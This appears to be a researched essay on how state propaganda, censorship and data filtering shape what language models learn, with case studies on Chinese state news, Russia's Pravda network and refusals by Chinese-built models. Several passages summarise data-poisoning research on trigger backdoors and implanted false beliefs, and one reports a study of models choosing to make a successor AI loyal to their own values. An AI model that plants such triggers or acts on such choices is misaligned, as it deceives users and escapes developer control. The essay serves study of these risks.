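| Added text | Is China an autocracy? | Are its local elections fair? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
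| General web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government | Yes, under a multi-party system |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a hybrid | Yes, but with some problems, such as candidates needing approval |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

The win rate counts only how often an answer was more favourable, so 80% could consist of slight changes in tone, but the answers in the table differ by more than that. The difference between the two kinds of news matters most, since both came from state-controlled papers and covered similar topics. The topic categories were as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may still have covered more flattering events. But some of the effect probably comes from the scripts repeating the same phrases for the same ideas, which makes those phrases easy for a model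 to learn.

The effect spread to other languages in proportion to how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. If mainland propaganda also shifts answers in traditional characters, Ahmed and colleagues' comparison of the two scripts will understate its influence.

Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model, and reached the same conclusions. The effect weakened when they translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, so post-training can offset some of what a model learns from propaganda. They also warn that the order of training probably exaggerates the effect. Text influences a model more when it comes late in training, and these models were trained on the state news last. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among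 trillions of other tokens.

### Chinese, English and 37 other countries

If state media in a commercial model's corpus has a similar effect, the model should answer questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers into a common language, and nine research assistants judged which was more favourable without knowing the language of the original question. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, but only 52.8% of the time when it was about other countries, so the model wasn't simply more favourable in Chinese on every subject.

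The test was extended to more models, with language models as judges. The judges rated the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The result held for questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Several models were also kinder to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese.

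English isn't a neutral baseline, though, because English-language journalism about China is often critical. A gap between two answers doesn't show which is closer to the truth. As with the two scripts, the gap could also come from what the writers think of China's government, or from post-training.

Looking at more countries helps with some of this. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Iceland. Turkmenistan's government can influence most of the Turkmen text a model learns from, which wouldn't be true of any one government for Spanish or Arabic. They asked about 134 questions per country in both English and the national language. The less free a country's press was on Reporters Without Borders' index, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power compared with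 the English answers. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

The pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so it doesn't come from a general warmth in languages such as Turkmen. It also mostly held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. Patriotism alone could produce the same result only if it were stronger wherever the press is less free. That is possible, particularly if people who feel less patriotic don't dare to write.

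However, planting and deletion both lower a country's press freedom score, so the pattern doesn't show which of them is responsible.

A smaller study in the paper's supplement suggests that the mechanism isn't limited to propaganda. Waight and colleagues examined public health communication about vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries and again found signs that institutions influence models' answers, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country. Most people would welcome this kind of influence, in which a health ministry shapes the training data by publishing its vaccination calendar everywhere in the same words.

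### Newer models

The paper spent about a year and a half in review, and by then companies had retired most of the models in it. The researchers therefore repeated the phrase test, the Chinese-English comparison and the country comparison on models that were current in the spring of 2026. They did not repeat the pretraining experiment on a new model.

*Model Audit*, a page on the researchers' project site, reports that all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports on his website, solomonmg, a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China. A correlation of −1 would put every country exactly on a downward-sloping line.

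Comparing a model's answers in two languages doesn't reveal a bias that affects both equally, whether that bias comes from the corpus or from post-training. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the more favourable answer in Chinese only 59% of the time, which could make it look less biased than the other models. But its English answers were already strongly in favour of China's government. When *Cross-Model Audit* compared models with each other in the same language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

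The replications also leave out every question that a model refused in either language. In the country comparison, *Cross-National Audit* reports refusal rates of 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5. If DeepSeek's model refuses mainly the awkward questions, the excluded answers are missing not at random, like deleted posts, and the remaining two-thirds may give the wrong impression.

Messing also reports that newer models complete the state phrases far more often than the older ones did. One would expect this from larger models, but some of the increase may come from changes to the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models received an extra instruction to continue the text directly and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. Scoring used the best match anywhere in the output, so longer answers had more chances to match. Comparing state phrases with general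 phrases within the same model avoids this problem, and the earlier result held in that comparison.

### Text added, never removed

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single part of their work is decisive. Their collections capture only some of what the state writes and almost none of its indirect influence. Nobody can observe how a commercial model would have answered without training on state media, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely the Llama experiment resembles commercial training. They argue that state influence best explains all six studies together. They also have no evidence that governments set out to influence models, and the scripts were meant for newspaper readers.

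The paper makes a convincing case about planted text. The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, the phrase test shows that commercial models trained on such news, and the comparisons between languages show the bias that should result. The paper offers much less evidence about deletion. It names censorship as the state's other power over training data, but every step of the experiment adds documents, and none tests the effect of removing criticism.

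The general web pages come closest to such a test. The researchers removed the pages that copied state media, but training on the rest still made the model more favourable to China's government, possibly because censors had already removed much of the criticism from the Chinese web. But the original model had learned nearly everything about China from English, so almost any text written in China might have moved it in the same direction. Some official language probably remained as well. The model's odd claim that China holds elections under a multi-party system may be a garbled version of the official phrase "multiparty cooperation", which refers to small parties that accept Communist leadership.

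To separate these explanations, researchers would need a fourth set of documents that adds posts deleted by censors, from an archive such as China Digital Times, to the same web pages. If the model then became less favourable than after training on an equal amount of text from the censored pages alone, deletion would have been part of the reason.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Scripted news makes up a large share of what Chinese websites say about the Party, but someone without a state's resources might want to know how little text is enough to influence a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured this for a very simple association in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. They planted documents that taught a model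 to produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

One hundred planted documents were not enough, but 250 worked on every size of model from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, that would mean about 3.5 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If about 250 documents are also enough for larger models, which nobody has shown, an attacker would need far fewer than earlier work assumed.

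In a second experiment, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The effect again depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. But the association slowly weakened when the researchers kept training the model on ordinary text alone.

These results don't show that 250 articles could teach a model that China is a democracy. A trigger phrase presumably appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so no other documents compete with the planted ones. But a vast number of documents discuss whether China is a democracy, and many say that it isn't. A model can also learn to produce gibberish without learning any false claim.

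Work on implanted beliefs comes closer to propaganda. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained models further on AI-written documents that all took some false claim for granted. To measure how deeply a model had absorbed the claim, they tested whether it relied on the claim in problems several steps removed from it, and whether it kept to the claim when challenged or told to examine its own answer. They also tested whether the claim looked like normally learned knowledge in the model's internal activity. The planted claims often passed all these tests, but those that contradicted basic world knowledge were more fragile and easier to tell apart from real knowledge.

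Suppose a government plants a false story that management and workers in a provincial town settled a dispute through mediation. The story contradicts nothing a model is likely to have learned, because disputes do end that way and the model may never have seen a document saying that this one didn't. Dull, plausible claims about obscure places are probably among the safest for a government to plant.

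### The Pravda network

One possible case of propaganda planted for models comes from Russia. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, had published some 3.6 million articles by early 2025. It writes almost nothing itself and instead collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. This tactic has become known as LLM grooming.

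The following month NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted both the figure and the explanation. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts and had used obscure ones designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards. On 22 April 2025 they tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned false claims that the press had widely debunked, and five concerned very specific claims that they had found only in Pravda articles, for example about biological laboratories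 in Armenia. They gave each chatbot every prompt in English four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. All 34 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts or the very specific ones. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims linked to one. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids rather than been groomed.

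A data void, a term from research on search engines, is a subject that people can search for but that reliable sources barely cover. For a well-known event, thousands of good pages push the bad ones down the search results, but if only one network of websites has ever written about a laboratory, those websites come first. A chatbot that searches the web before answering gets the same results. It can warn the user that the source is unreliable, refuse to answer, or repeat what it found.

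The chatbots in the test usually warned the user, but not always well. Of the 34 answers with a Pravda link, four used it to support the false claim. Of the other 30, only one identified the site itself as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes a fabricated story sound like an open question.

There is good evidence against NewsGuard's more alarming reading. If the network had corrupted the chatbots in general, its claims should have appeared in answers to ordinary questions, and they didn't. But the two explanations are less opposed than the paper's title suggests. Nobody else had covered these claims because Pravda's sources had largely made them up, so inventing a story also created a subject with no other sources. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void on purpose, and an operation that did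 this would produce the results they found.

Their test is also weak evidence about training data. It counts links, which come from a web search made when the question is asked. If a model had learned a false claim from Pravda articles during pretraining, it could repeat the claim without linking to anything. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 didn't use a Pravda link to support it. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, while nearly all the links came from Copilot. Neither NewsGuard's test nor this one can show whether the chatbots picked up those claims from other websites, learned them in training, or just agreed with a leading question.

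Pravda's articles can also enter a corpus indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia articles cite the network, and nearly every developer trains on Wikipedia. Lawfare describes how a separate Russian operation, Storm-1516, passes invented stories through so many fringe outlets that the stories eventually reach search results. A chatbot can then repeat them, even though the operation wasn't aimed at chatbots.

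Data voids can also close once fact-checkers write about a story, because a search can then find their articles. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney tried some of NewsGuard's prompts again. UTS (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the stories, one about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump and one about Volodymyr Zelenskyy banning Trump's social network, and linked to fact-checkers. The writer calls this anecdotal, but it is consistent with data voids closing in this way.

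Reliable publishers can also create a void by making their reporting hard to reach. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) points out that many prominent Western newspapers charge for access and block AI companies' crawlers, while state media are free. As a result, chatbots often send people to state media.

### What deletion does to the price of planting

Pravda's stories had no competing accounts because they were invented. A censor can give a story about a real event the same advantage by removing the other accounts. In the factory town, fifty copies of the mediation story make up about 91% of the text if only five stray replies survive. With all 300 of the residents' posts still online, reaching that share would take 3,000 copies. Under the formula for mixing planted and original text, the number of planted documents needed for a given share is proportional to the number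 of other documents left, so deleting 98% of the posts reduces the number of copies needed by about 98%.

Even if a developer removed 49 of the 50 copies as duplicates, the last one would be the only document that explained why the road was closed. A model might not learn anything from one document in training, and Souly and colleagues needed 250, which is a reason to be cautious about very small numbers. But a chatbot that searches the web needs only one document, so anyone who asked it about the ring road would get the mediation story, probably with a link to the state news agency.

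## What happens when researchers delete a subject from the training data?

A model trained on almost no text about a subject answers questions on it barely better than chance, while its other abilities hardly change. Researchers have shown this by filtering training data themselves, which lets them study deletion separately from propaganda. Their experiments suggest that deleting text is an effective way to keep a model from learning facts, but that adding text does more to change how a model tends to behave. Text in other languages replaces surprisingly little of what is missing.

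### A model without one area of biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could release a model publicly without also releasing knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from the complete data. To filter the data for the others, they had an existing AI model list 6,178 technical terms from research papers on the subject. The strictest filter discarded every document containing two or more of these terms, about 8.4% of pretraining documents. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

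The filter was deliberately crude, with terms that included "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". In a set of labelled documents, it caught 98% of those about the subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the subject. More than a third of that set was about the subject, a far higher share than on the web, so most of what the filter removed in practice was probably harmless.

To test what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of 1,273 questions, each with four possible answers. Multiple-choice tests can overstate knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on this one, and three other models got 405 of the questions right when given only the answers. The researchers dropped those 405 and also ran a stricter test in which the options never appear together. A program adds each answer to the question separately and calculates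 the probability the model assigns to it, adjusting for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Test | Complete data | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Without the options, the filtered model did no better than chance. With the options, it still scored ten points above chance. It probably used clues in the wording, because it also got 49% of the 405 discarded questions right. But the model trained on everything scored only 36.3% on the stricter test, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove. Llama 3.1 8B, which trained on far more text, scores 46.3%.

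The filter might also have removed so many biology quizzes that the model was unfamiliar with the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the biology questions, and the gap between them remained.

The filtered models could still use information about the subject when it was in the prompt. The researchers wrote another 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models pretrained on text from which cues about particular people, places and organizations had been removed. When given evidence, these models checked claims better than ordinary ones, apparently because they relied more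 on that evidence.

So a model that had never trained on a post about the ring road could still summarize a resident's account well if a web search found one. It would summarize the official story about mediation just as well, and would have learned nothing that contradicted that story.

### False documents on top of deletion

O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching the filtered models falsehoods would lower their scores further. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite 24,453 papers on the subject in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other was drastically altered and full of references to high-school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the data for the last stage of training. In the factory town example, this would mean comparing a corpus with the posts deleted to one with the posts deleted and an official story added.

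The false documents brought no convincing improvement over deletion alone. Strangely, they often raised the filtered models' scores by leading them to more right answers. O'Brien and colleagues offer two guesses about what went wrong.

One possible explanation is that the documents, though false, were full of biology. A model that has seen little of the vocabulary can't tell which answer sounds right, and the rewritten papers may have taught it enough to exploit clues in the test. But according to the paper's appendix, the false documents were more likely to raise scores in tests that weren't multiple-choice. That makes the explanation less convincing, because such clues should help most when a model can compare the options. It could still be right, since an answer that sounds like biology can seem probable on its own, but the clues would have to be subtler.

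Their other guess is that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the errors didn't form a consistent false account. That fits the work of Slocum and colleagues, whose documents all treated the same false claim as true and often did implant belief in it. If so, the result is also limited as evidence about propaganda, since fifty outlets reprinting one script will agree with each other.

A simpler possibility is that the rewritten papers still contained a lot of truth, because an error that a non-expert won't notice has to appear among correct statements. O'Brien and colleagues say that false text can't teach a model correct facts if the rewriting is done properly. Researchers could check whether it was by searching the rewritten papers for answers to the test questions.

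The test was also badly suited to detecting false beliefs, because it counts right answers and the filtered model was already at chance on the stricter version. If a false paper taught the model something that isn't among the four options, the model would still have to guess and would still score about 25%. Its score would fall only if the paper happened to teach one of the three wrong answers listed. Researchers would have to question the models directly about the documents' false claims to find out whether the models had learned them.

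The experiment suggests that a false account is a poor way to keep a model ignorant of a subject, because any account introduces its subject, but it doesn't show that insertion fails. A model trained on the story about mediation learns that the town has a shoe factory and that its workers had a dispute. If the mayor wanted nobody to hear of a dispute, the state news agency would have done better to publish nothing.

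### Removing text about AI, and adding it

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not on tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Other groups had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared deletion with insertion for a tendency of this kind. People write a lot about AI systems that deceive or overpower humans, and the researchers wanted to know whether training on such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. They trained four models of the same size as O'Brien's. The first trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed the 9.3% of pretraining documents that mentioned AI or told stories about hostile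 robots and the like, and replaced them with more of the remaining text. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of AI-written documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

The models then answered questions with two options. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back 1,503 others to see whether any effect would spread. This table shows how often each model chose the bad option:

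| Training text | Situations covered by added documents | Situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Here, adding good examples had a much larger effect than deleting the text about AI, though it involved far less text. Doing both had little more effect than adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had rarely seen an AI facing such a choice, whereas the added documents often described an AI that considered the bad option and rejected it.

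Adding bad examples had a much weaker effect than adding good ones, perhaps because the web already has so many bad ones. If most documents about a subject take one view, a few more barely change the balance, but the same number taking the opposite view can change it a lot. Adding favorable documents about a government that is widely criticized online could therefore have a large effect.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to deletion, because the researchers wrote about 2,800 documents for each covered question, which is close to training on the test. That can't explain the drop from 40% to 6% on the held-back questions, however. Deletion also had a real effect. The filtered model chose the bad option 31% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice, so it still had some other basis for choosing. An obvious candidate is text about how people and institutions behave.

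Together with the biology experiment, this result supports the distinction between knowledge and tendencies, though two experiments with different tests can't settle it. Publishing is probably the better way for a government to get models to speak well of it, but deletion is the better way to keep them from knowing about a specific local event.

### Deletion in one language

Censors can't remove what foreigners write, so if models easily carried facts from one language to another, foreign coverage would make up for much of the deletion at home.

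Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, continued pretraining a small English-trained model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. They chose 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, and removed them from the Persian text in different ways but left the English text unchanged. The model then had to pick the true ending of a Persian sentence from five options. The wrong endings were plausible, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. A model with no Persian training scored 26.0%, a little above the 20% expected from guessing.

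| Persian training text | Text removed | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Sentences stating both halves of a fact removed | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Every sentence naming the subject removed | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Those sentences replaced with neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0% |

Removing random sentences did not lower scores, so the drop came from losing the facts rather than from having less text. The models still got about 52% right in English. But when the model trained without Persian text about the subject got a fact right in English, it also got it right in Persian only 39.9% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the model trained on the complete text.

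Facts about world-famous subjects carried over from English 41.5% of the time, compared with 25.0% for facts about Persian subjects. The typical famous subject appeared 196,000 times in the English text and the typical Persian subject 284 times, so the model had mostly not learned the Persian facts in English. Facts about a shoe factory in a provincial town would carry over even less often, since the factory might not appear in the English text at all.

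For the last row of the table, Oji and colleagues replaced the deleted sentences with bland ones that named the person but left out the fact, and the model did worse than when they put in nothing. They suggest either that the model formed a shallow representation of the person in Persian, which weakened the link to what it had learned in English, or that repetitive sentences harm models in general. The gap of 4.4 points on 500 questions could be due to chance, but it was 7.2 points with easier wrong answers. If the effect is real, several hundred cheerful posts about a lantern festival might not only dilute the record but also make it harder for a model to use what it had learned about the town from foreign newspapers.

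Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how far mentions of a fact in one language can replace mentions in another. They invented 2,048 facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted each one into the training data a set number of times in each of two languages. They trained a small model on English and Arabic and found that, when they tested it in one language, a mention in the other was equivalent to 0.9% of a mention in the tested language. In a model with 7 billion weights, the figure was 5.9%. At that rate, replacing one deleted mention takes about 17 mentions in the other language.

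Models seem to share little between languages mainly because the languages use different tokens. When Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English with separate sets of tokens, it shared essentially nothing between them. This fits Waight and colleagues' finding that state news in simplified Chinese spread most strongly to traditional Chinese. A report in a Taiwanese newspaper could therefore do more to inform a model's answers in simplified Chinese than the same report in English would. All these models are small by commercial standards, and the rise from 0.9% to 5.9% suggests that larger ones share more.

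### Piecing a fact together from hints

The Persian experiment also shows that a model can learn a fact without seeing any sentence that contains both halves of it. After Oji and colleagues removed every such sentence, the model still did much better than when they removed the subject altogether. They think it learned from nearby sentences. For example, one might name Einstein, and the next might say that he spent his last years in Princeton.

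A model can sometimes do this with hints that are much more scattered. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) further trained GPT-3.5 only on the distances and directions between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". Each document gave one measurement, with some error added, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away from the place being described. Afterwards, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France, and what people eat there, though no document had mentioned any of this.

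The model had already learned roughly how far Paris is from other cities. Once training links the new name to Paris, the model can easily predict thousands of distances, so reducing its error on each document probably strengthens that link. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the documents in a prompt and didn't let the model write out its reasoning, it essentially failed.

The paper examined whether a model could reconstruct dangerous knowledge that a developer had censored from its training data, which is the same problem as reconstructing a deleted protest. It found some evidence that models can do this, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

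Later work has found more cases of the same kind. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, and the model could identify which chatbot had produced a piece of text, though the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists further examples, including a model that trained on 19th-century names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century.

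But Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that models can fail to combine facts they have learned. Their models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts, such as who somebody's closest friend was or when that friend was born. They still failed when asked for the birth date of the person's closest friend, unless the person had appeared in pretraining text that combined facts in this way. Nine ways of adding such text helped the models answer new questions about the people it mentioned, but never about anyone else. The models had to answer at once, so a model that writes out its reasoning first might do better, provided it recalls both facts.

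Hints about the ring road might include a notice that the number 6 bus was diverted for three days, a lawyer's post about unpaid wages in the shoe trade and a reply asking whether somebody's brother was home yet. A person who read all three together could guess what had happened. A model would have to connect them across trillions of tokens of other text, whereas the city experiment gave its model about 5,000 measurements for each hidden place and little else. A model is therefore much more likely to infer a deleted national scandal from hints than a local one.

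### How many mentions does a fact need?

Most censorship is partial, so the training data still contains a few direct mentions as well as hints. In Gaber and colleagues' experiments, models trained without any mention of an invented fact answered questions about it no better than chance. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the number of mentions doubled.

On such a curve, the damage from deletion depends on the share of mentions censors remove. Deleting 80% of them undoes a little over two doublings, whether an event started with 1,000 or 300. Cutting 300 mentions to the five stray replies undoes almost six. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten eventually, and a very famous event could probably lose most of its mentions with little effect.

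These numbers don't apply directly to a commercial model. Gaber and colleagues wrote documents that each conveyed the fact, whereas most posts about the blockade wouldn't mention the dogs. Larger models, however, tend to need fewer examples. There may also be no definite number of examples at which a model learns a given fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that a model can answer correctly partway through training and wrongly later, so the paper measures recall against the number of encounters with a fact instead of looking for the moment the model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through the training of a model with a billion weights and found that the model recalled frequent facts better, but that frequency alone didn't determine which facts it kept.

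Current models also provide some evidence. *KoAGE* (2026) tested five models from 2025 and 2026 on newly coined Korean words. The models did better on words that appeared more often in a collection of Korean text, and also on words that had been around longer. The collection is only a stand-in for the models' training data, which the developers haven't published.

Methods that reduce the computing power needed for training can worsen the loss of knowledge. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) studied one that stores numbers with only four bits. In small models, it raised the average prediction penalty by less than 1%, which a developer might well accept, but the models needed about 1.3 times as many mentions to learn a fact. Facts that appeared one to four times were affected most, and those that appeared 32 times or more were hardly affected. A fact that censorship has made rare would be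 among those affected, and the average penalty, which developers usually watch, would barely show it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result for anyone who wants a subject to survive. The researchers tried to stop a very small model from learning Spanish by filtering it out of a collection of simple stories in English and Spanish. When the filter missed even a few of the Spanish stories, the model's predictions in Spanish improved quickly. Languages are an easy case, though, because every Spanish story teaches much the same words and grammar. With a protest, a surviving post about the wages teaches nothing about the dogs, so a few posts might be enough for a model to learn that the protest happened but far too few for it to learn how it happened.

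### An experiment on political text

These filters all differ somewhat from state censorship. O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught nearly every document on a whole field, while Chinese censors in 2011 removed only about 80% of posts even in the most flagrant cases. Censors also tend to target an event and leave the surrounding subject alone. A model trained on the remaining text still has the material to invent a plausible answer, but a model that has seen almost none of a field's vocabulary does not. Censors leave the official account in place, whereas a word list would remove it with everything else.

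A closer test would use real political events in a country whose platforms delete little, so that researchers start with something near the full record. Suppose they collect 400 local protests with about 100 documents each, 80 of them critical of the authorities. They assign the protests at random to four groups and change the training text as follows:

| Treatment | Critical documents | Other documents | Critical share |
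|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Delete 72 critical documents | 8 | 20 | 28.6% |
| Add 180 uncritical documents | 80 | 200 | 28.6% |
| Delete 72 documents at random | about 22 | about 6 | about 80% |

The two middle rows end with the same balance of opinion, so any difference between them must come from something else, chiefly the 72 critical documents removed from only one of them. The last row shows how much of deletion's effect comes from having fewer documents of any kind, much as the random removal did in the Persian experiment. The added documents would have to vary enough in wording that they aren't removed as duplicates.

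Because each protest has its own treatment, a single model can cover all four rows. Gaber and colleagues did the same when they varied how often different groups of invented facts were mentioned. Researchers can't tell from one model whether the changes also alter its attitude to authorities in general, since that would affect its answers about every protest. They would need a separate model for each treatment, which a university or a government institute could afford. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from start to finish at about $35,000.

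The documents should be spread throughout pretraining instead of coming at the end, and every model should get the same post-training. The questions should be open-ended, because multiple choice would hide the difference between a model that invents an answer, one that denies there was a protest, and one that says it doesn't know. Repeating the questions in a second language, whose text was left unchanged, would show how much foreign coverage makes up for the changes.

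Earlier studies have tried parts of this design. Waight and colleagues added state news to Llama 2 but removed nothing, and O'Brien and colleagues planted false documents only in models whose training data they had already filtered. Tice and colleagues added and removed text separately, but they didn't match the amounts, and they measured models' behavior rather than their knowledge of events. If the arithmetic of deletion and insertion is right, a model in the political experiment should blame the police about equally often in the two middle rows, but when asked what the police brought, it should mention the dogs far more often for protests where the researchers had only added text.

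## Is a model that will not answer ignorant or holding back?

Chinese-built models that refuse to discuss famous events, or give false answers about them, have often learned the facts and are withholding them. The evidence for this is good, but nearly all of it concerns events that people outside China have written about at length. Nobody seems to have checked whether the same is true of local events, such as a blockade at a provincial shoe factory.

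A model's answer seldom shows whether it is ignorant or holding back. Suppose a protest closed the ring road, and somebody asks a model why the road was closed. If the model declines to answer, its developer may have trained it to avoid discussing protests, or to decline whenever it is unsure. If it talks vaguely about social harmony, it may be avoiding the subject or may not know anything more specific. If it confidently blames a burst water main, it may be guessing or repeating a falsehood that post-training encouraged.

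A model can also refuse to discuss an event it never learned about, simply because the question mentions police and workers in China. To show suppression, researchers therefore need evidence that the model learned the answer.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared four models built in China with five built in the United States. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek, from 2025. The American ones were versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT. Pan and Xu asked each model 145 questions, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered events that Chinese platforms had censored, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before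 it blocked the whole site.

When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the essential facts, such as an answer about Gao Yu that didn't say she is a journalist who was arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate in this sense. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American models' range of 6% to 10%, though BaiChuan had fewer chances to be wrong because it refused most of the questions.

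Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question's premise. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Others left out the main point, such as an answer about internet censorship that didn't mention the Great Firewall. Others were made up, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. That answer looks like a guess by a model whose training data rarely mentioned Liu, because a developer who wanted to hide him is unlikely to have chosen that story. But a model that has learned to avoid the true answer may also give a false one instead.

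Pan and Xu accept that decades of censorship have left gaps in Chinese text, and they tried to find out how much the training data could explain. They reasoned that if it were the main cause, models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. Models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu conclude that training data, market demand and technical limits can't fully account for the results, and that companies probably restrict answers to comply with the government's rules. They add that their study is observational and can't rule out that any of these three factors played a part.

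This is convincing about refusals, but deletion was never likely to cause refusals. Gaps in the training data should mainly cause wrong answers, and the comparison between languages covered only refusals. The less sensitive questions don't separate the two explanations either. Pan and Xu chose subjects that the government lets people discuss, and searched Baidu to check that information about them was available. Censors had presumably deleted less about these subjects, so a model should know more about them even if its developer suppressed nothing.

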